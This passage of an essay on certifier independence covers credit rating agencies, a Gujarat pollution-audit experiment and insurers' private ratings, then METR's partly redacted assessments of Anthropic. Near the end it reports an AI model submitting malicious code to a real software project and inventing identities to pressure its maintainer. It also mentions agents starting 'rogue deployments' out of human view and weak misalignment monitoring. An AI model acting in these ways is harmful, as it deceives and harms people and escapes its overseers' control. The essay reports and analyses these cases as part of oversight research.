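Regulation can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules covered corporate bonds. Elamin reports that Benmelech and Dlugosz found downgrades of corporate bonds to be relatively mild and stable over time, while those of structured products in 2007 and 2008 were far more severe. The same agencies rated both, and issuers paid for both kinds of rating. Partnoy's view predicts that competing agencies will lower their standards to attract clients, but when S&P began rating insurers, which a single agency had previously dominated, it was stricter than that agency. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating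 Agencies* that reputation makes agencies rate honestly, and that regulators have distorted ratings by relying on them.

Regulation seems more useful for explaining why the agencies had so little to fear, because rules that require ratings keep L small, where L is the fraction of business an agency loses in a scandal.

### What the failure cost the agencies

The stock market did react to some of the bad news. On 21 May 2008 Moody's said it was investigating errors that might have led to undeserved triple-A ratings, and its shares fell 15% that day, a loss of $1.7 billion.

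Löffler studied how Moody's shares responded to its ratings of companies and governments between 1998 and 2010. When Moody's reversed a rating change it had made within the previous three months, its shares fell about 0.4% on average, which added up to a 31% loss over the period. The shares did not consistently fall when a highly rated borrower defaulted. If this pattern reflects what investors punish, an agency has more reason to avoid reversing recent rating changes than to make its ratings accurate.

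Legal penalties took much longer. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Justice Department and a group of states, and Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in 2017. Moody's payment was larger than its 2007 profit of $701 million. But at an annual discount factor of 0.9, a payment of $864 million due in ten years was worth only about $300 million in 2007, and nobody could have been sure then that it would come.

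The agencies also kept their market. The big three issued 98% of the ratings by SEC-recognised agencies in 2008. The SEC had recognised ten agencies by 2010, but Jeon and Lovo found in 2013 that the newcomers had made little difference. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but many private contracts and investment guidelines still called for ratings. In a law review article covering events up to January 2020, Bradshaw still described the agencies as having a powerful, almost governmental position in the economy.

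S&P lost much of the market for rating commercial mortgage securities after the procedural mistake described earlier. Baghai and Becker showed that it regained some of that business after easing its standards. Investors might have preferred S&P to become stricter, but issuers chose the agency.

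## How much does it matter who pays the certifier?

We can't tell from the mortgage crisis how much damage issuer-pays did by itself, because fees, products and house prices all changed together. A cleaner test would change the payment arrangement for some clients, chosen at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such a test with factories and pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

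### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to both the plant and the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the average plant paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

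The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and moved about half of them to a new system for two years. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor it had to accept. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks and without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit if they were in the half whose readings best matched the engineers', and 35,000 if they were in the least accurate quarter.

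Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, and that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

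The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported much more truthfully at the plants in the new one, where clients could not choose their auditor. These firms had the same name and record under both systems, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also cut their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power for slightly exceeding a limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

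Because every plant in the new system got the whole package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. In the condition s ≤ q, random assignment reduces the client share s to zero, since the plant can no longer reward or dismiss its auditor. The repeat readings raise the exposure probability q. If an auditor lies about ten plants and each has an independent 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that engineers visit at least one is 89%.

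Some of the evidence helps separate the effects of the reform's parts. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, so this pay probably had its own effect. The higher flat fee probably did little by itself, because it added about 21,000 rupees to an auditor's income while honest measurement added about 26,000 to its costs. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency even if a central pool paid them, and without repeat readings, plants could pay auditors secretly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the whole arrangement between auditor and client matters, but weaker evidence about who pays the fee. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, according to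 J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Reputation had not disappeared under the old system. The companion paper *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that worked for plants free to choose their own auditor. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but a few were fairly accurate. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, and its clients faced about 22% fewer costly penalties. With so few firms, the difference in pay could easily be chance. But the head of the regulator said it could tell good auditors from bad, so a clean plant, unlike a dirty one, had reason to pay extra for a believable report. A reputation for accuracy could therefore keep a few auditors in business while most plants bought leniency.

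### When S&P started charging issuers

Nobody has run a similar lottery for bond ratings, but the early 1970s are a fairly good substitute. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did not follow until July 1974. For four years the two agencies rated many of the same bonds while different people paid them.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P switched to charging issuers, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings.

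S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. The higher ratings cut the interest an issuer paid by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found that the increase occurred only where S&P could expect higher fees or where the borrower was less creditworthy and so most wanted a generous rating.

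The comparison shows that S&P became more generous, but not that its ratings became worse. It might have been too strict when investors were paying. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that contracts with issuers create a useful tie between issuer and agency, presumably because an issuer will tell more to an agency it has hired. Bonsall found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that charged investors. This seriously challenges the usual reading of the 1974 switch. Better information could also explain why ratings rose mainly for weaker borrowers, whose prospects are harder to judge from outside, but it doesn't so easily explain why ratings rose where fees were higher.

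Studies of more recent ratings mostly support the suspicion that payment by issuers biases ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, the ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which is funded by subscriptions, and found that Rapid Ratings was quicker to identify companies heading for default. Its ratings also changed more often, which some investors dislike because a fund may have to sell a bond that is downgraded.

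Two studies of credit rating agencies suggest that it also matters who pays a certifier's competitors. Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, which issuers pay, into a serious third competitor to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Xia studied Egan-Jones, which investors paid, and found that after it began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to the company's credit risk.

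Both results make sense if clients and readers use a second opinion differently. When issuers pay the rival agency, a dissatisfied client can more credibly threaten to leave, whereas when investors pay it, readers can compare its rating with the first agency's and more easily notice a generous one. But neither Fitch nor Egan-Jones chose its markets at random, so other differences between those markets could explain part of the results.

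A rating agency can also depend on the companies it rates through its owners, not just through fees. Moody's went public in 2000, and two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two had important stakes more favourably than S&P did. The difference was larger when the stakes were larger and older. S&P also charged issuers, so the payment model can't explain the difference.

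### The case for letting the seller pay

Having buyers pay certifiers would remove any influence that sellers gain by paying them, but readers may then learn less, even from a perfectly honest certifier. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) shows why with a model of one seller, one buyer and one certifier.

Suppose half of all products are good and half are bad, and only the seller knows which is which. A good product costs $70 to make and is worth $100 to the buyer. A bad one costs nothing to make and is worth $20. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $60, so nobody makes the good ones.

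If a certifier offers sellers a test for $25, the seller of a good product takes it, sells for $100 and makes a profit of $5. The seller of a bad product has no reason to take it. Buyers therefore know that every uncertified product is bad, even though the certifier hasn't tested it.

If the buyer has to order the test, the buyer learns nothing about the product from a missing certificate. Suppose sellers of good products ask $90, and a test costs the buyer $7. Always testing would waste money, because no seller of a bad product would then ask $90, but if buyers never tested, every seller would ask $90. In equilibrium, one in ten products priced at $90 is bad, so a buyer who skips the test has a 10% chance of losing $70, an average loss equal to the $7 price of the test. Buyers test about 78% of the time, which leaves a seller no better off asking $90 for a bad product than asking $20. In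 the other 22% of cases, the buyer pays $90 without knowing what the product is worth.

A certifier that charges buyers profits from their uncertainty about quality, because a buyer who already knows the quality won't order a test. In Stahl and Strausz's model, such a certifier sets the fee that leaves the market as opaque as possible. A certifier that charges sellers has no such incentive and earns more, which may help to explain why most commercial certifiers charge sellers. Stahl and Strausz find that charging buyers can be better for society if tests are subsidised, so that buyers pay less than the certifier's costs. Germany's Stiftung Warentest, a subsidised tester of consumer goods, used to order products from their makers but now buys them in shops, because makers had tampered with the items they sent.

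The model assumes that the certifier tells the truth. Stahl and Strausz call capture a primary concern but leave it out, partly because a seller of a bad product would like to bribe the certifier whoever pays the official fee. But a seller that also chooses the certifier doesn't need to offer a bribe, because it can hire a more lenient certifier. The benefit of letting sellers pay also depends on certification being voluntary. Where the law requires every company to have a certificate, as in the Gujarat scheme, few companies can reveal anything by going without one, so having someone else pay loses little information.

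Investor-pays also has a practical weakness. Once one investor knows a rating, others can learn it without paying, as the agencies discovered when photocopiers spread. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, concludes that investor-pays leads to too little information, while issuer-pays is efficient if the agency can force disclosure but otherwise distorts what investors learn. To keep investors paying, an agency has to keep its ratings from everyone else, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

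Investors may not want an accurate rating. Someone who owns a bond gains if its rating rises, and someone betting against it gains if the rating falls. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could be expected to scrutinise the rating.

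### Private letter ratings

American life insurers are investors who pay for ratings and want them to be high, because state regulators base insurers' capital requirements on credit ratings, much as bank regulators did before 2008. For many bonds, insurers now rely on a private letter rating, which the agency doesn't publish. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, describes these ratings as disclosed only to the investor who pays for them. According to other accounts, the issuer also sees the rating, so investors may not be the only ones paying.

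Life insurers' holdings of such bonds grew about tenfold in under a decade, to $478 billion in 2025, or 8% of the assets in their general accounts. Much of the growth in private ratings came from smaller agencies. According to IMF figures reported by Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated roughly 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to about 7,000.

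A better rating can be worth a lot to an insurer. Under rules that took effect in 2021, an insurer must hold capital equal to 6.0% of the value of a bond rated BB−, but only 3.2% for one rated BB+, two notches higher. On a $100 million bond, the higher rating frees about $2.9 million of capital without making the bond any safer.

Regulators were among the first to warn of the problem. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates the state regulators, has an office that assesses insurers' securities. In 2023 its director, Charles Therriault, said the office had seen "growing and often material discrepancies" between agencies' ratings of the same security. He added that regulators would have been "completely blind" to the problem if insurers had not been required to disclose private ratings to them, as Insurance Journal's *Insurers Fume at Proposal That May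 Crimp Private Investments* (2023) reported.

In 2024 the NAIC's analysts looked at 109 securities that had moved from the NAIC's own assessment to a private letter rating the year before. According to The DESK's *Rules & Ratings*, nearly all received a better grade from the private agency, by 2.74 notches on average. The gap averaged 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Insurers have most reason to seek a private rating when they expect a better result, so the figures measure how much insurers gained by switching, and probably overstate how generous private ratings are in general.

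The agencies objected strongly, and the NAIC withdrew the report. When Fitch used the report's figures to argue that not all private ratings were equally reliable, KBRA, one of the smaller agencies, replied that Fitch was relying on retracted data to break into a growing market. Fitch answered that NAIC studies published in 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Egan-Jones had earlier defended its position in the private market, attributing it partly to "excellent performance" (Carrier Management, 2023). Egan-Jones is also the agency whose arrival apparently made S&P more careful when investors paid for independent opinions on public companies.

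The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, nevertheless reached a similar conclusion, warning that private ratings appear to be systematically inflated relative to public ones. Morningstar, which owns a rating agency, said the academic research contained errors. Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use* reports both views and adds that the withdrawn NAIC analysis still influences work at the European Central Bank and the IMF.

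The Chicago study is more convincing because it measures how often the bonds defaulted. Drexler and Polacek found that bonds with investment-grade private ratings defaulted at a rate of 0.43% a year between 2021 and 2025, compared with 0.09% for bonds with investment-grade public ratings. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that private ratings were inflated by about one notch overall and three notches among investment-grade bonds. Among riskier bonds, the annual default rates were similar, at 0.80% for privately rated bonds and 0.87% for publicly rated ones. Only 64 privately rated bonds defaulted, so the estimates could change a good deal in a recession.

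Insurers say they use private ratings to keep sensitive information confidential. The Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) adds that more borrowers now raise money privately and that insurers want the higher returns. Drexler and Polacek tested the confidentiality explanation using the new capital rules, which raised requirements much more for some insurers than for others. Large insurers that stood to lose more from the rules increased their use of private ratings more, starting as early as 2018, when they already knew the rules were coming. If insurers mainly wanted confidentiality, both groups should have turned to private ratings about equally.

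The people who bought the bonds don't seem to have been fooled. Privately rated bonds paid about 1.26 percentage points more interest than similar publicly rated bonds with the same rating, partly because they were harder to sell and partly because they were more likely to default. Once Drexler and Polacek accounted for the interest rate, a private rating did not help them predict whether a bond would default. So the insurers were paying for ratings that investors did not believe, because the ratings still counted under the capital rules.

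An insurer makes some use of the ratings it pays for, but under the capital rules the main user is the regulator, which checks the insurer's safety on behalf of people with life insurance and pensions. The insurer chooses and pays the agency and benefits from a good rating, just as a bond issuer does. It is therefore misleading to call this arrangement investor-pays and conclude that investor-pays failed.

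Since 2022, insurers have had to give the NAIC the agency's reasoning as well as the rating. Since 2024, a bond without such a report has carried a capital requirement of 23.8%. By 2025, insurers that had lost more from the new capital rules no longer held more privately rated bonds than others. Drexler and Polacek think the disclosure rules may have made ratings harder to inflate. If so, showing the reasoning to one expert reader helped even though the public still couldn't see it. But insurers may instead have finished adjusting to the new requirements, and the result doesn't show that the ratings became more accurate. The NAIC has also given its office the power to challenge ratings. Drexler and Polacek list it as taking effect in January 2026, while KBRA says it has been delayed.

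### When payment has the largest effect

The 1974 switch suggests that issuer-pays by itself has a modest effect on ordinary ratings, about a fifth of a category. The estimated inflation in private ratings is several times larger, and the Gujarat reform removed about four-fifths of false reports. These figures measure different things, and only the first comes close to isolating the effect of the fee, but they fit the idea that payment matters most when the certifier is unlikely to be caught.

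In 1974, S&P rated companies that published their accounts, and Moody's publicly rated the same bonds. Readers were therefore fairly likely to notice an inflated rating, so S&P had reason to favour only unusually valuable clients, which is roughly the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found. Almost nobody checked pollution readings in Gujarat, so a certifier there could gain by lying even for a small client.

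Who pays the certifier also matters more when a good attestation works as a regulatory licence, as ratings did before 2008. A plant in Gujarat wanted to avoid penalties and an insurer wanted to hold less capital, and neither needed to persuade a sceptical buyer. The effects of payment and regulation are hard to separate, because a rule that rewards good ratings also determines what the paying client wants.

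Changing who pays does less to increase a certifier's effort. An auditor paid a flat fee from a central pool has no client to please, but it still saves money by skipping the visit and making up a reading. Lucas (2023) similarly argues in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them accurate. In Gujarat, the auditors also knew that an engineer might repeat their measurements a week or two later.

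## What are readers asked to take on trust from AI evaluators today?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Governments have an interest in the answer because a company whose models help to build their successors might improve them faster and faster. The engineers in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again, but outsiders have no comparable way to check METR's assessment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

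### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff inside the company. That adds up to about half a year's work for one person. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and the use of AI at work. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. The access included measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

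*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran its own tests and produced many of its own numbers. At Anthropic it worked from records and interviews, so readers have to trust Anthropic's honesty as well as METR's.

It would have been hard for Anthropic to invent data that stayed consistent through eleven weeks of questions, but much easier to leave something out. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR told readers about the change, so they at least know that nobody outside Anthropic has answered the question.

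### Around twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR added that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.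 That range would mean Anthropic now makes between 13 months and nearly three years of its old progress in a year.

METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Mowshowitz points out that outsiders who look only at released models on the same index could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's models, and otherwise the old pace. Adding the models that Anthropic kept internal rules this out, but readers have to take those scores on trust from Anthropic and METR.

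So the benchmark figures alone don't get a reader to "around twice". METR reached that judgement partly from evidence the public cannot see.

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 0.8 times the old rate and everything else 0.2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

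Evaluators are much easier to trust when they publish their facts, as a smaller piece of evidence shows. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR published the figure, explained that people had voted with emoji, and treated the result as very loose evidence. Readers can decide whether they agree with that assessment without having to trust METR's judgement.

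Many people will have seen only the conclusion. The summary of an Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omits the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had a contractual right to redact confidential material from the published text. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

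METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods, not from more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, although METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

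The gaps matter most for predictions. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions is that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. This may be more important than the headline figure because it concerns future progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so by Shlegeris's test this conclusion relies on facts the reader doesn't have.

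METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. METR's honesty would almost have been enough if the hidden figures had all pointed clearly to one answer, but with ambiguous figures readers also depend on METR's skill in weighing them. Cotra had argued against this kind of reliance six weeks earlier, and METR itself wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

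Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may well be right, but an evaluator with weak hidden evidence could give the same impression. A reader who finds the public case unconvincing therefore has only METR's reputation as a reason to think the full case is stronger.

Readers can check whether METR's range follows from the published benchmark analysis, and whether the reasons METR gives for why it might be wrong make sense. They have to rely on METR's reputation for the narrowing of that range to "around twice", the claim about bottlenecks, and the assurance that the table leaves out nothing important. They also have to trust METR's disclosure that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

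### A request from Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the unredacted report. On 4 December Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide either the report or the missing information. White called the information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White conceded that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

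Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction seems right. The danger White described comes from competitors reading the material, and METR's staff had already read it in confidence. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak more than a small research team, and the members would need expert help to interpret it. Even so, a confidential copy would let someone who doesn't need Anthropic's cooperation for future work read the evidence. The public still couldn't check METR's conclusions but would no longer depend on a single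 outside reader.

White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This agreement is weaker support than it may appear, because Anthropic supplied the data. The conclusions also fit the company's public position. White's letter gives accelerating progress as the reason the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to "pace the frontier". Anthropic also sells AI, so it may not mind readers learning that its models are improving quickly.

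### How the terms have varied

METR's arrangements with developers have changed considerably in little more than a year, and not always in the same direction. After METR's GPT-5 evaluation in 2025, Sato listed the redactions in reply to an online comment. By November 2026, the assessment itself included a similar list.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reviews a report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether any redaction mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

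METR found the redactions fairly small and justified on balance, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only the redactions about differences between models were material to METR's assessment, and Anthropic added some information about these to the public report at METR's suggestion. Readers of that report still relied on METR for what the redactions contained. METR also reproduced a checklist of assumptions that it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but could not publish Anthropic's responses.

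In some ways this served readers better than the arrangement in November 2026, when METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it. But it depended on Anthropic putting the evidence into its report and then redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that it had not published. Because the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An evaluator that examines only redactions will miss anything a company never wrote into its report.

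METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether the AI agents these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such a deployment very hard to stop. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, the model's raw written-out reasoning, and non-public information.

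None of the four companies had the right to approve the report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after seeing METR's private findings, the published report could look the same. This resembles the rating shopping that bond issuers practised before 2008. Even if no company leaves, the option gives an evaluator that wants a company to stay a reason to avoid upsetting it.

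METR was unusually open in acknowledging that its need for good working relationships had influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions, such as how hard to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

Readers can't judge whether each of these choices was sensible, because METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers can follow its published reasoning about what agents could do, but they have to rely on its reputation for the claim that nothing left out would have changed the result.

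A month later, OpenAI still had the right to approve publication of METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether a developer has this right seems to depend on the company and the project, so readers can't assume that one METR report follows the same rules as the last.

For its November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa. These terms protect METR's conclusions better than the evidence for them, because Anthropic could not make METR say that progress was slower but could redact most of METR's best reasons for thinking it was faster.

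Access has continued to grow. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Akinai (2026), in the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. More access should make METR's conclusions more accurate, but it will also widen the gap between what METR knows and what readers can check unless METR can publish more.

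### Findings that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid

A reader who has to rely on METR's honesty can at least check whether it publishes things that developers would rather it didn't. "Around twice as fast" is a poor test of this, for the reasons given above. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more useful, because Anthropic had made a claim and METR could embarrass it by disagreeing.

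In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. It objected to the small sample, framing and coarse answer options of a survey of how staff used the model, which was part of the evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully.

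METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own evaluations and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Readers can judge for themselves whether a small survey supports a strong conclusion, and they can look for reports of automated research. They have to trust METR mainly about the miscounted response and the non-public material it drew on.

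METR also published two versions of the review, the original and one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and recommended the original. This partly solves the problem in Frenkel's model, where clients can see an agency's leniency but investors cannot. The October 2025 review had given readers less information. METR disclosed that an earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems, and METR had added some new ones. But without the earlier draft, readers can't tell whether METR also conceded a point on which it was right.

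METR criticized how Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described AI's effect on the speed of its research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR had also read, gave a central estimate of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall speedup was above two. Using other figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

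Anthropic's public statement was true, but it would have been equally true if the figure had been 1.2. Like a pass mark in Lizzeri's model, it showed readers only which side of a line the company was on. Outsiders could not have known how close the line was unless someone like METR had read both versions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgement relies on a private report and other data that readers can't inspect.

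In October, METR also criticized the August report's section on misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Private evidence again made METR less reassured, because examples missing from the public version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

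An evaluator that wanted only to please Anthropic would probably not have written these criticisms, so they are good evidence that METR is willing to annoy a company it works with closely. They are weaker evidence about what it would do in a more serious case. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and in at least four of them METR accepted the main conclusion that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would have accepted it every time if the risk really was low, but a captured one would have accepted it too, perhaps while criticising the arguments to look independent. METR has not yet published the finding that would damage Anthropic most, that a model the company was already using posed a high risk of catastrophe, so we can't tell from its record whether it would.

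### A government institute and a consulting firm

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asks readers to trust its investigations of an incident in its own testing. In July 2026 it was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made up identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

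The institute later replayed the scenario and published the results. For example, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Readers have to trust the institute's count, but they can draw their own conclusions from the result. They can also compare the institute's account of the incident with the one Anthropic published, and the two organisations would not necessarily want to protect each other. The statement about harm is harder to assess because it depends on how thoroughly the institute looked for damage that its own test might have caused. The institute has no fee at stake, but it does have a reason to hope that it finds nothing.

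Anthropic has also named Accenture, a consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. Accenture is far better known than METR and has much more business to lose. But most of that business has nothing to do with testing advanced AI, so its reputation is limited evidence of its skill at that work. Accenture may also have little to lose from a mistake in this new field, as Hunt argued of rating agencies and new kinds of securities. METR's published reviews let readers see how it reasons when the evidence is public, which gives them some basis for trusting it when the evidence is hidden. Accenture will need a similar record before readers can trust it on the same basis.

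## Who pays AI evaluators, and what else do they need from developers?

When a developer releases a powerful model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. About 68% of the evaluations, or roughly 353, were internal. The other 166 or so came from a small number of outside organisations, and the same ones recur in different developers' cards.

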